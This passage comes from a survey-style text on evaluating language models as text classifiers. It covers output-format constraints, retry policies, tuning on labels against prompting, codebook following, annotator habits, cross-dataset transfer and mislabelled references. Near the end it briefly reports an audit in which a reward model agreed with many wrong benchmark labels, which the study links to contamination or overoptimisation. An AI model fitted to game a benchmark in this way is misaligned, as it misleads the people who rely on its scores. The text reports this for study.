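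The dispute involves both asking for a format in the prompt and enforcing it by blocking tokens, which often occur together. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated their effects on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. When they couldn't parse a structured answer, they looked for it by other means, so most of the loss they measured should come from worse reasoning. The table shows the average change in percentage points compared with free text, with the models' extended thinking turned off.

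| Model | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1, 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open models in the study lost accuracy on average, mostly because they were asked for a format. The three newer commercial models did not lose accuracy when asked for one. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy dropped sharply when the format was enforced, but the drop came from XML, Markdown and LaTeX. With enforced JSON, it lost 2 points on the science questions and gained 2 to 4 points on the other tasks.

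*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, attributing the loss mainly to enforcing JSON rather than requesting it. On school mathematics problems, requesting JSON raised the scores of two of three open models and lowered none by more than 3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that enforcement itself does no harm if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. Suppose that, without enforcement, the model writes the correct answer in the required form with probability P. If the restriction allows that answer, its probability becomes P/Z*, where Z* is the product of the Z values for each token in the answer, and Z is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens at that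 step. Each Z is at most 1, so the probability cannot fall.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that a correct answer in the wrong form is scored as wrong. In the earlier example, restriction raises the probability of "joy" from 0.15 to 0.375, but it also removes "happiness", which a more lenient scorer would have accepted. The proof also assumes that the restriction doesn't change the model's reasoning, although enforcing a format can prevent a model from reasoning before it answers. That might explain Llama's loss of 25 points, though confirming this would require checking the model's outputs.

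Nguyen and colleagues tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and their results support the proof. Restricting answers to ones that could be correct helped most, by up to 17.4%. For a puzzle whose answer always has four letters, for instance, they allowed only four-letter answers. In a labelling task, a list of valid labels restricts answers in the same way.

Letting a model reason first and format afterwards usually recovers most of the loss. Lee and colleagues found that the quality of Qwen3-32B's writing fell by 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but by only 0.5 when it wrote freely and then converted the text. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), drafting freely first raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 15.2% to 39.0%, counting only correct answers in valid JSON.

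On this evidence, some current models still lose accuracy, mainly open ones that have to reason inside the required format. Several newer commercial models, all small and cheap, lose no accuracy when they answer in JSON. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which quite possibly do at least as well.

Most of this research concerns problems that take many steps to solve. Choosing an emotion for a short line probably needs less written reasoning, so output rules should usually lower scores less. The changes of −2.8 to +4.0 points in Mishra and colleagues' tests are more relevant to labelling than the large losses in mathematics.

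### Count it as wrong, drop it or try again?

An evaluator can also ask the model again when an answer is unreadable, instead of counting it as wrong or dropping it. Suppose a prompted model labels 1,000 texts and gives 900 readable answers, of which 720 are right. When asked again about the other 100 texts, it gives 60 readable answers, of which 30 are right. A tuned classifier gets 76% of the same 1,000 texts right and always gives a valid label.

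| Policy | Calculation | Accuracy | Compared with the tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count unreadable answers as wrong | 720 / 1,000 | 72.0% | Loses |
| Drop them | 720 / 900 | 80.0% | Wins |
| Retry once, count the rest as wrong | 750 / 1,000 | 75.0% | Loses |
| Retry once, drop the rest | 750 / 960 | 78.1% | Wins |

If all 100 unreadable answers contained a correct judgment, the model's accuracy would be 82%. Until someone reads the raw answers, the first run shows only that the accuracy is between 72% and 82%.

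*When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports two scores to separate judgment from formatting. The first counts correct answers in any form, and the second counts only those given in valid JSON. The difference between them shows how many correct answers are lost because of formatting.

Dropping the unreadable answers flatters the model in this example, since only half of the recovered answers were right.

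A retry is fair as long as a formatting failure triggers it, because the evaluator can detect that failure without knowing the correct label. *BenSyc* (2026), a Bengali benchmark, retries malformed answers and records those that still fail. It sets the temperature to 0 for classification, so an identical request will usually produce much the same answer. A retry is more likely to help if it tells the model what was wrong or restricts the output to the allowed labels.

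## What does training on a dataset's own labels teach?

Jev never gives an invalid label, and correcting its default answers closed only about a quarter of its gap to the published methods. Training on a dataset's own labels closes much more. To measure how much a modest number of labels helps, Šuppa and Kopčan gave several methods the same 500 training examples. They compared the methods on 13 scores from 11 of their test sets. The essay dataset DREsS supplied three of the scores because its essays are graded separately on three qualities. The question search and the tuned models also used another 376 to 1,000 labelled examples as a validation set to choose among candidate versions.

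| Method | Median gap closed | Reached the published score | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, fixed correction per class | 23% | 0 of 13 | $0.04 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 3 of 13 | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| Jev, optimized questions | 72% | 3 of 13 | $1.66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tuned with LoRA | 97% | 6 of 13 | 1.03 GPU-hours |

The gap is the difference between Jev's score with a prompt alone and the score of the published method, which usually had the full training set. LoRA nearly closed this gap with a few hundred examples, so the rest of the training set may add little. Qwen3.8-27B is probably also stronger than many of the models it was compared with, which would make the labels look more valuable than they are.

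Šuppa and Kopčan developed their question search on eight of the 13 scores and saw the test results while doing so, which could have inflated its results. On the five scores they added later, the median was again 72%, but results ranged from 33% to 106%. They ran LoRA only once per dataset. With one exception, the methods trained on 500 labels beat the published ones only on test sets that Šuppa and Kopčan had partly rebuilt, where the comparison is less exact.

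### How the question search works

The search leaves Jev unchanged. It looks for questions whose answers help a small statistical model predict the reference labels.

1. A language model rewrites the original question in several ways, and Jev answers every version for 400 labelled examples.
2. For each version, the software fits a logistic regression, which takes Jev's probabilities as input and predicts the reference label. It scores the version on examples left out of the fit.
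3. The language model sees the four best versions and the eight examples they handled worst, and proposes 20 new ones. A new version may also show Jev eight labelled examples similar to each text. This step runs four times.
4. The best questions, alone or combined, go to the validation set. A candidate must gain at least one point there to be kept, and the chosen one runs on the test set once.

Most prompt-search methods rate a question by how often the model's first choice is right. This can discard useful answers. Suppose Jev has to order two events in a news story. For some pairs it gives "before" a probability of 0.55 and "vague" 0.35, and for others 0.85 and 0.05, so its first choice is always "before". If the annotators labelled the less certain pairs "vague", a regression can learn that 0.35 is enough for that label, which makes the question useful.

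The new search adapts an existing method called GEPA. On the eight scores used for development, standard GEPA closed a median 35% to 40% of the gap, while the new search closed 72%. When Šuppa and Kopčan added labelled examples and a fitted correction to GEPA, it closed 66%, which was not significantly different from 72%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the labelled examples and the fitting, not from a better way of inventing questions.

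On TB-Dense, a regression seems to have learned an annotation rule that was dropped from the question. The original question included the annotators' 80% rule for choosing a specific order of events over "vague". One optimized question leaves the rule out and says only that "vague" means the position is not given. Using that question with a regression of 42 fitted numbers raised the score from 54.4 to 62.4.

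Wording and examples matter more on the stance dataset EZ-STANCE. With the same kind of regression, the original question scored 64.5 on the validation set and the optimized questions scored 79.8.

Once the search has found its questions, the regression needs fewer labels. Refitting it on 50 examples closed a median 55% of the gap, compared with 75% on 400. But the search had already used all 500 labels to find the questions, so this doesn't mean that 50 are enough. Some questions also still used examples from the full 500. For the seven sets of questions that showed Jev no labelled examples, the median with 50 labels was −2%.

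The cleanest test of tuning compares LoRA with the optimized questions on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, with the regression refitted to that model's answers. LoRA scored higher on all 13 comparisons, eight of them significantly. It scored 68.9 against 45.3 on TB-Dense, but only 96.4 against 94.3 on LifeTox. The search had designed the questions for Jev, so they may have suited Qwen less well. Even so, LoRA probably learned something from the 500 examples that the questions and the regression did not capture.

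### Tuning on political codebooks

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tuned models on far more labels. They prepared the three political datasets that Mishra and colleagues later used to test whether models follow definitions. From four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, they kept Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B after basic checks, such as whether a model could name the category when given its definition word for word. They tuned both with LoRA, putting the whole codebook in every training prompt. The table shows weighted F1 on the development sets.

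| Texts | Labels | Training examples | Llama, prompted | Llama, tuned | Mistral, prompted | Mistral, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 20,978 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| US protests | 8 | 4,710 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Party manifestos | 142 | 8,081 | 0.19 | out of memory | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Halterman and Keith describe the improvement as "up to 55%", which is Mistral's relative gain on the reports from Pakistan, where its score rose by 29 points. Its relative gain on manifestos was larger, about 150%, but from a very low score. On protests both models gained only 7 points, and a model that always chose the most common label would have scored 0.51. Halterman and Keith suggest that the protest articles are harder to classify because of their length.

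The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training labels, levelled off after about 10% of the examples. That fits the finding that a few hundred labels can produce most of the improvement from training.

Part of the gain on manifestos may come from learning the output format. Halterman and Keith read 62 of untuned Mistral's answers and found that 45% broke the output rules, for instance by giving several labels or inventing one. The long label list probably lowered the untuned model's score too. In later tests by Mishra and colleagues with only 49 labels, untuned Mistral scored about 0.4, as high as the tuned model in the table. The texts and prompts were not identical, but shortening the list may have raised the score about as much as tuning on 8,000 examples did.

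### Does tuning make a model follow the codebook?

Training with the codebook in the prompt could have taught the models to apply its definitions, but Halterman and Keith report their tests of this ability only for untuned models. In one test, they added a rule that a category does not apply if the text mentions an elephant, then checked whether the model followed the rule only when it was relevant. Both models did poorly.

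Mishra and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three datasets and repeated the audit in which they attach every definition to a different label. The table shows how tuning changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Texts | Mistral, kept original mapping | Mistral, matched new definitions | Llama, kept original mapping | Llama, matched new definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
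| Protests | +10.8 | −3.9 | +9.9 | −3.0 |
| Violence in Pakistan | +29.4 | −0.2 | +19.0 | +1.2 |
| Manifestos | +7.8 | −0.1 | +4.6 | +2.0 |

Tuning made both models keep the original mapping more often on every dataset and in all 60 comparisons of individual rearrangements. The only reliable increase in following the new definitions was 2 points, for Llama on manifestos. On protests, both models followed them less. With the correct codebook, tuning raised weighted F1 in all six cases, so an evaluator who looked only at these scores could conclude that the models had become better at applying the codebook.

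The result makes sense given the training data. If every text labelled "rally" in the training set fits the codebook's definition, a model can learn the label from the texts alone, without using the definition. When a project revises its rules, a tuned model may therefore keep applying the old ones, even with the new codebook in its prompt.

The audit doesn't show whether the model has become better at recognising rallies, because a model that had instead learned the annotators' quirks would also keep answering "rally".

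### How much can similar examples explain?

Labelled examples can raise a score without tuning if a search picks the ones most similar to each text. Mishra and colleagues added 8 such examples to Mistral's codebook prompt for manifestos, and weighted F1 on the test set rose from 0.40 to 0.55. With 20 examples for the reports from Pakistan, it rose from 0.55 to 0.77. Randomly chosen examples lowered scores in all 12 comparisons.

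Mishra and colleagues then removed the language model and gave each text the most common label among its retrieved examples. This method, k-nearest-neighbour classification, turns each text into a list of numbers and finds the k training texts with the most similar numbers, without using any definitions. Across the development and test sets, it recovered 74% to 75% of the gain on manifestos and 88% to 93% on the reports from Pakistan. On the test sets, that corresponds to scores of about 0.51 and 0.76. The researchers left out the protest data because the gain there was too small for a stable percentage.

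On these two datasets, a vote among the labels of similar texts gave most of the benefit of retrieved examples. The language model beat the vote in five of six comparisons, but by only 1.5 to 5.6 points, and its advantage was largest where similar texts had different labels. The benefit is still real, since two reports of drone strikes should get the same label under any sensible codebook, and a vote will often find it. But a large gain from retrieved examples is not evidence that the model has worked out the annotators' rules.

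Mishra and colleagues also showed that models take the meaning of a label from examples much more readily than from definitions. In one test, they gave every definition a different label. Mistral's F1 under the new mapping was about 0.02 when the retrieved examples kept their old labels, and between 0.49 and 0.70 when they relabelled the examples to match.

Models can adopt a different labelling rule when the labels on a prompt's examples are changed consistently. This is compatible with an older finding by Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, that giving the examples random labels often hardly lowers accuracy. Random labels offer the model no alternative rule to follow, but the examples still show it the list of labels, the format and the kind of text, and it can fall back on what it already knows.

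In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) found something similar for general instruction tuning. They trained some models on task descriptions stripped of everything except the possible outputs, and others on instructions whose examples had wrong answers. Both groups did about as well as models trained on the proper instructions. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning the output format.

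### Learning the annotators

A model can also learn the habits of the individual people who wrote its training examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied language datasets in which crowd workers had written the examples. Telling a model which worker had written an example improved its performance, and models often did worse on examples from workers absent from the training data. In the usual random split, the same people contribute to both the training and test sets, so a model can score higher by learning their habits. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people produce the two sets.

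The effect could be weaker in labelling tasks, where annotators choose only the label and don't affect the text. But an annotator who always labels complaints as anger will still do so in both halves of a random split.

Some labelling habits may be common to several datasets. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) describes models of individual annotators for emotion in speech. In most comparisons, one of these models predicted the ratings of people in other collections better than models trained on averaged ratings. If annotators in different projects share habits, a model that has learned those habits will also do well on new datasets, so a transfer test will not reveal them.

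### Two readings of the gain

A tuned model may score higher because training taught it the construct, meaning the concept behind the labels, such as hate speech. Training may also have raised the score by teaching it patterns specific to the dataset: how common each label is, where these annotators drew their boundaries, and which topics or words tend to go with which label. Both explanations can be true of the same model, and they predict different results only on certain kinds of new data.

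| New data | If tuning taught the construct | If tuning taught the dataset's habits |
|---|---|---|
| More texts from the same source and annotators | The gain remains | The gain remains |
| Another dataset with the same label name | Much of the gain remains, perhaps after a new cutoff | The gain shrinks or turns into a loss |
| Artificial test cases with clear answers | The score rises | The score changes little |

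An ordinary test set is of the first kind, so it cannot separate the two readings. Training a model on one dataset and scoring it on another, known as a transfer test, can separate them at least partly.

### Where the gain carries over

The best support for the construct reading comes from a study of hate speech. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) tuned eight language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on each of three datasets, then tested them on the other two and on two more used only for testing. They measured AUC, so a badly placed cutoff could not lower a model's score.

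Their tables allow 96 comparisons between a model tuned on one dataset and a prompted model of the same family and size, both tested on a different dataset. The tuned model ranked the texts better in 90 of them. For example, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.61 on the dataset HateXplain when prompted, and 0.84 after tuning on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Tuned models also usually did better on HateCheck, a set of constructed cases that test specific difficulties such as negation. Learning the habits of one dataset's annotators is unlikely to explain these results.

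However, the prompted scores may be too low. Girón and colleagues took each probability after the model had written a short justification, which has often already settled the answer as "Yes" or "No", and this can make the model's ranking of the texts cruder. They also tuned base models but prompted chat versions, some of which were compressed.

The six exceptions show that transfer can fail badly. After tuning on HateXplain, Mistral with 24 billion parameters scored 0.92 on that dataset but only 0.52 on HateCheck, which is close to guessing. Its HateXplain score gave no sign that it would do so poorly on HateCheck, where the prompted version scored 0.88.

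A model's size or pretraining seems to affect how well what it learns from one dataset transfers to another. After training on *Measuring Hate Speech*, the largest of the three training sets, the four encoders had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.75 on HateCheck, while the eight language models had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.97. Perhaps the language models already had a usable representation of hate speech that only needed adjusting, while the encoders had to learn one from the dataset.

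Results on emotion in speech are mixed. *VoxEmo* (2026) reports that Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes sound as input, beat its best prompted score in 11 of 12 tests where it was trained on one collection and labelled another. Training on MELD raised its macro-F1 on IEMOCAP from about 59 to 81.6, almost the 82.4 it reached with IEMOCAP's own labels. It can't have learned IEMOCAP's quirks from MELD, so the gain must have another source, such as better use of the sound or of the answer format. But training another model, Audio Flamingo 3, on IEMOCAP or on the collection CREMA-D lowered its score on other collections in four of six cases.

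*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) also favours the construct reading. It reports that models tuned to rate how natural a reply sounds beat the untuned model on every dataset tested, including those they were not tuned on.

### Where it does not

The result is the opposite for exam questions. Bloom's taxonomy sorts exam questions into six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating, and teachers often disagree about a question's level. In *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification*, Faraji, Molavi and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on each of five datasets that use these levels and tested it on all five. They also prompted GPT-5 without examples.

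| | Weighted F1, average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, on the dataset it trained on | 0.83 | 0.76–0.91 |
| BERT, on the other four | 0.55 | 0.31–0.76 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.74 | 0.71–0.76 |

The BERT models always matched or beat GPT-5 on the datasets they were trained on, but on the other datasets they beat it in only one of 20 cases. A team choosing between the two on a single benchmark would pick BERT, which would probably be the wrong choice for a new teacher's questions. Faraji and colleagues attribute the drop to subjective labels. But BERT is also a small model, and one of the datasets has only 126 questions, so in some cases it may have learned too little.

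Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, looked more closely at what fails to transfer. They used three English datasets, GoEmotions (Reddit comments), XED (film subtitles) and BRIGHTER (social media), which all label anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. They trained one RoBERTa encoder with a separate output layer for each dataset, so that all three layers could classify the same texts.

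The layer trained on BRIGHTER's labels labelled 71% of 2,765 BRIGHTER texts as showing fear, while the one trained on GoEmotions labelled 8%. Yet the two layers ranked the texts by fear in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so they differed mainly in how much fear a text needed to get the label. Correcting only for how common each label was in the training data halved the average difference between the layers' probabilities across all five emotions.

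Öhman and Koufakou trained separate models and tested each on another dataset. Here too, a wrong cutoff could hide most of a model's ability. The model trained on XED had an average F1 of 0.02 on BRIGHTER. Refitting the cutoffs on BRIGHTER's development data raised this to 0.56, compared with 0.70 for a model trained on BRIGHTER. New cutoffs did not help the XED model on GoEmotions, where its F1 stayed at 0.17, compared with 0.57 for a model trained on GoEmotions.

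Changing the cutoffs cannot fix a wrong ranking. Overall, the transferred models lost 55% of the native models' ability to separate texts with a label from texts without it, and for surprise they lost 82%. The layer trained on XED ranked the line "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" above 77% of texts on surprise, while the layer trained on BRIGHTER ranked it above only 5%. Neither ranking is clearly a mistake, since the two datasets may use the word "surprise" differently.

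This can change a study's conclusions. Öhman and Koufakou compared tweets from 2016 and 2017, none of which were in the training data. The layer trained on BRIGHTER detected more surprise in the 2016 tweets, while the layer trained on XED detected more in the 2017 tweets.

A drop in score between datasets does not prove that a model has learned the annotators' conventions. Detectors of machine-written text also score lower on other datasets, even though whether a machine wrote a text is not a matter of an annotator's judgement. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), one classifier's F1 fell from 96.9 on the benchmark it trained on to 67.2 on another. It must have learned features of the texts that did not hold elsewhere. Subtitles and Reddit comments also differ in much more than their labels, so differences in the texts could also explain the losses Öhman and Koufakou found.

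What a model learns can also depend on who assigned the labels. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) describes models trained on observers' ratings of emotion in podcasts. These models predicted observers' ratings in other collections well, but predicted speakers' ratings of their own feelings less accurately. They had learned how people sound to others, which is a real construct but different from what self-reports measure.

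To separate the effect of labelling conventions from that of differences in the texts, two teams would have to label the same texts under different codebooks. Researchers could then train one copy of a model on each team's labels and compare both copies with the prompted original. If each copy beat the original only on its own team's labels, the gain would come from learning that team's conventions. If both copies beat it on both sets of labels, they would have learned something the two codebooks share.

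## When the model and the reference label disagree, which is right?

When a dataset's label is wrong, a tuned model that matches it gains a point, while a prompted model that reads the text correctly loses one. The score alone does not show how often this happens. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) lists three possible explanations for a disagreement: the model is wrong, the label is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one defensible reading. A fourth is that the label is right under a convention that the prompt left out. In principle, an evaluator can tell these apart by asking careful readers to judge the disputed items, some with the annotators' rules and evidence and some without.

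| Explanation | Readers with the annotators' rules and evidence | Readers without them |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong | Choose the label | Choose the label |
| The label is a mistake | Choose the model's answer | Choose the model's answer |
| Several labels fit | Split | Split |
| The label follows an unstated convention | Choose the label | Choose the model's answer |

MELD's waving line, labelled from the video clip, belongs in the last row.

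To separate mistakes from legitimate differences, researchers need to know the annotator's reasons. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) describes an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as misunderstanding the instructions, and human label variation as different labels that are all valid. According to *EVADE* (2025), the VariErr NLI project applied this distinction by asking annotators to explain their labels, then collecting judgments on whether each explanation supported its label. Most datasets contain no explanations, so researchers usually have to relabel the texts.

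### How many labels are mistakes?

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, looked for labelling mistakes in four datasets on factual consistency, where each label records whether a text agrees with its source. Four language models relabelled 640 test examples. Where the models' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label.

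The models disagreed with 18% to 39% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and the researchers found that 6% to 21% of all labels were wrong. In one example, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but it is labelled as not supporting the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016." Averaged over the four datasets, the models disagreed with 28% of labels and 13% of all labels were wrong, so the models were right in slightly under half of the disagreements. When their confidence was above 95%, they were right in over two-thirds.

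The table shows accuracy before and after the corrections. The last two models had trained on other examples from the same datasets, with their original labels.

| Model | Tuned on these datasets | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 73% | 83% |
| PaLM 2 | No | 71% | 81% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Yes | 76% | 73% |
| DeBERTa-v3, first tuned on a related task | Yes | 87% | 87% |

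The corrections reduced the best tuned model's lead over GPT-4 from 14 points to 4. However, the procedure favours the prompted models, because nobody rechecked the labels they agreed with. A mistake shared by the models and the original annotators still counts as a correct answer. With only two possible labels, every correction changed the label to match the models' combined answer, which raised that answer's score.

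The plain DeBERTa-v3 model lost 3 points when about 13% of the labels changed. It must therefore have matched the old, wrong label on about 8% of all examples and the corrected label on about 5%. It had probably learned some of the pattern in the annotators' mistakes, although a weak model might also find the same examples confusing for the same reasons the annotators did.

Agreement with wrong labels can also be a sign that a model has been fitted to a benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a statistical method for flagging suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. One leading reward model (a model that rates other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, while similar models agreed with 38%. According to the study, this is consistent with contamination or with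 too much optimisation for the benchmark.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* compares document classification accuracy on the original test set and on RVL-CDIP-N, a separate collection with the same kinds of categories. Seven tuned image models were 22 to 28 points less accurate on RVL-CDIP-N, while four prompted vision-language models were 36 to 41 points more accurate and Jev was 18 to 23 points more accurate. If one collection were simply harder, both kinds of model should have done worse on it.

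When researchers trained and tested the tuned models on corrected labels, the image models' drop shrank to 9–20 points. The drop for LayoutLMv3, which uses a page's text and layout, shrank from 11 points to almost nothing. Some of the tuned models' advantage on the original test set therefore seems to have come from learning errors in the original labels.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models can improve on human labels. The task is to choose the dictionary sense in which a sentence uses a word. The researchers had frontier models relabel the standard training set, then retrained three older systems, with their designs unchanged, on the new labels. The systems gained several F1 points on test sets that the models had not relabelled. If the new labels had only reflected the models' own habits, they should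 not have helped on these tests.

Philippov and colleagues also had three lexicographers review suspicious test items, and changed a label only when two of the three agreed. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no correct answer. But the lexicographers agreed only moderately on the hard items, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54. Merging closely related senses raised both their agreement and the models' accuracy, so some of the remaining disagreement evidently came from distinctions too fine for experts to apply consistently.

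### When people disagree with one another

Ben Khalifa and colleagues had four new annotators relabel 200 lines from each of four emotion datasets, and counted the original label as a fifth vote. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.43 for MELD, 0.29 for DailyDialog, 0.27 for IEMOCAP and 0.14 for EmoryNLP. At least four of the five votes agreed on 35% of the lines, and most of those lines were neutral. Emotions such as fear, disgust and "peaceful" mostly got two or three matching votes at best.

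The researchers chose the lines so that every emotion was represented, so the samples may contain a smaller share of neutral lines than the full datasets. If so, the 35% understates how often people agree.

Ben Khalifa and colleagues conclude that many lines support several emotions. Low agreement could also mean that the new annotators were careless or did not know the original team's conventions. In support of their view, they found that disagreement was more common when the speaker's intent was unclear or the line contained no emotion word. A simple classifier given such cues predicted the level of agreement with an accuracy of 0.58 to 0.84. This support is limited because they coded the cues for only 100 lines per dataset, and calling the intent "unclear" is close to saying that people may read the line differently.

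Nakamura and colleagues tested the role of ambiguity more directly. They took one yes-or-no category and 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three of them, all doctoral students, labelled the texts without discussing them, and 13 language models labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. Apart from one older and weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. Texts that divided the students also tended to divide the models. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement both among people and between people and models.

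They argue that a human label should not automatically override a model's when the two disagree. That seems right when the human and the model both have only the codebook to work from. But the students had no shared training, and most of the codebooks were reconstructed from published articles. A project's own coders might share rules that neither the students nor the models knew. This is less of a worry because the main findings held for three studies with more detailed original codebooks.

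### What happens if any human label counts?

If several emotions are reasonable, an evaluator can accept any label that at least one annotator chose. Under this rule, the eight prompted models that Ben Khalifa and colleagues tested scored between 0.70 and 0.97, much higher than the original zero-shot scores on these datasets. But accepting more answers can only raise a system's accuracy. The published results don't include scores under this rule for a tuned model or for a baseline that always gives the same label, so they don't show how much of the improvement is due to the rule.

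The published kappas allow a rough estimate for a model that always answers "neutral". Let q be the share of neutral labels and κ the kappa. Suppose all five votes are identical on a share κ of the lines, and on the rest each vote is independent, with probability q of being neutral. This simple pattern reproduces the reported kappa. The share of lines on which somebody chose "neutral" is then

κq + (1 − κ)[1 − (1 − q)⁵].

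For MELD, this gives 0.43 × 0.482 + 0.57 × 0.963 = 0.756. The table uses each dataset's overall share of neutral labels, except in the fourth column, which assumes every emotion is equally common.

| Dataset | "Neutral", one label accepted | "Neutral", any human label accepted | The same, with equally common emotions | Eight models, any human label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.79–0.93 |
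| DailyDialog | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.81–0.97 |
| EmoryNLP | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.74–0.93 |
| IEMOCAP | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.70–0.88 |

If the DailyDialog sample had the dataset's usual share of neutral lines, always giving the same answer would match or beat six of the eight models. If the emotions were equally common, all eight models would score far above that baseline. The true baseline probably lies in between, and calculating it would require only the five votes for each line.

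The rule is most lenient where annotators agree least. EmoryNLP has far fewer neutral labels than MELD, but giving the same answer every time scores equally well on both because EmoryNLP's annotators chose a wider range of emotions for each line.

The rule also tends to shrink the gap between prompted and tuned models. Suppose a tuned model matches 70% of the original labels and a prompted one matches 60%, and the new rule accepts half of each model's mismatches. The scores become 85% and 80%, so the gap halves even though the rule accepts the same share of mismatches from both models. The original labels put the prompted model at a particular disadvantage only if the rule accepts a larger share of its mismatches than of the tuned model's.

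Accepting more answers can raise scores without changing the ranking much. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines image benchmarks built from pictures that models often get wrong. When it accepted additional correct classes, the score of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's original errors were on images whose original label was wrong. The ranking of the models under corrected labels stayed close to the original, with a Kendall's τ of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings).

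Ben Khalifa and colleagues also propose using a language model as a judge that decides, one emotion at a time, whether each is plausible. Six judges agreed with the human annotations at kappas of 0.32 to 0.67. The researchers describe the judges' false-positive rates, 14% to 32%, as low. But each published rate is exactly one minus the judge's accuracy, so it may be the overall error rate. If so, the table doesn't show how often a judge accepts an emotion that no person chose, the error that would inflate a model's score.

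### Which label do readers prefer?

Another approach is to show people both labels without saying where they came from. In *From Text to Emotion*, Niu, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2024) had GPT-4 label 500 texts from each of three emotion datasets. They kept the texts where GPT-4 and the dataset had no label in common, and asked four students, two per text, which label better described the emotion expressed.

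| Dataset | Texts | GPT-4's label preferred |
|---|---|---|
| ISEAR | People's accounts of emotional experiences | 62.3% |
| SemEval | Tweets | 68.2% |
| GoEmotions | Reddit comments | 71.1% |

Each of the four students preferred GPT-4's labels overall. This is evidence against treating every disagreement as a model error, but it covers only disputed texts and reflects the views of four people at one university. On GoEmotions, the paper's figures imply that 283 of the 500 texts were in dispute, and that the two students did not agree on a preference for 95 of those, about a third.

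The students also judged how well a label described the text, which is not always what the dataset measures. In ISEAR, people described times when they had felt a particular emotion, and that emotion is the label. GPT-4 often answered "shame" where the label was "guilt". The writer could still have felt guilty even if a reader thinks the account sounds more like shame.

Niu and colleagues then trained BERT on GoEmotions, once with the original labels and once with GPT-4's. Each version did best when the test labels came from the same source as its training labels. On a test set that used the students' choices to settle disagreements between the labels, the version trained on GPT-4's labels scored 0.524 and the version trained on the original labels scored 0.392. This result does not independently confirm the preference study, because the test set reused the students' choices, which had mostly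 favoured GPT-4.

### Comparing the spread of labels

Instead of accepting every human label equally, a score can take account of how many people chose each one. For a sarcastic comment, one annotator might choose amusement, another annoyance and a third neutral, so each label gets a third of the votes. The evaluator then compares these shares, p, with the model's probabilities, q. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

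JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = (p + q)/2.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much people's distribution of labels, p, differs from the model's, q. It is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q, and KL(p‖m) is the sum of pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) over the labels. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no label in common. If people split evenly between anger and sadness and a model always answers anger, the divergence is 0.31.

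*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompted models with human labels on 2,000 GoEmotions texts. Each model gave 40 answers per text, and the share of answers for each emotion served as its distribution. The prompted models' average divergence from the human labels was between 0.45 and 0.59, compared with 0.30 for a tuned RoBERTa. Fitted corrections reduced the prompted models' divergence by up to 14%, but they remained well behind RoBERTa.

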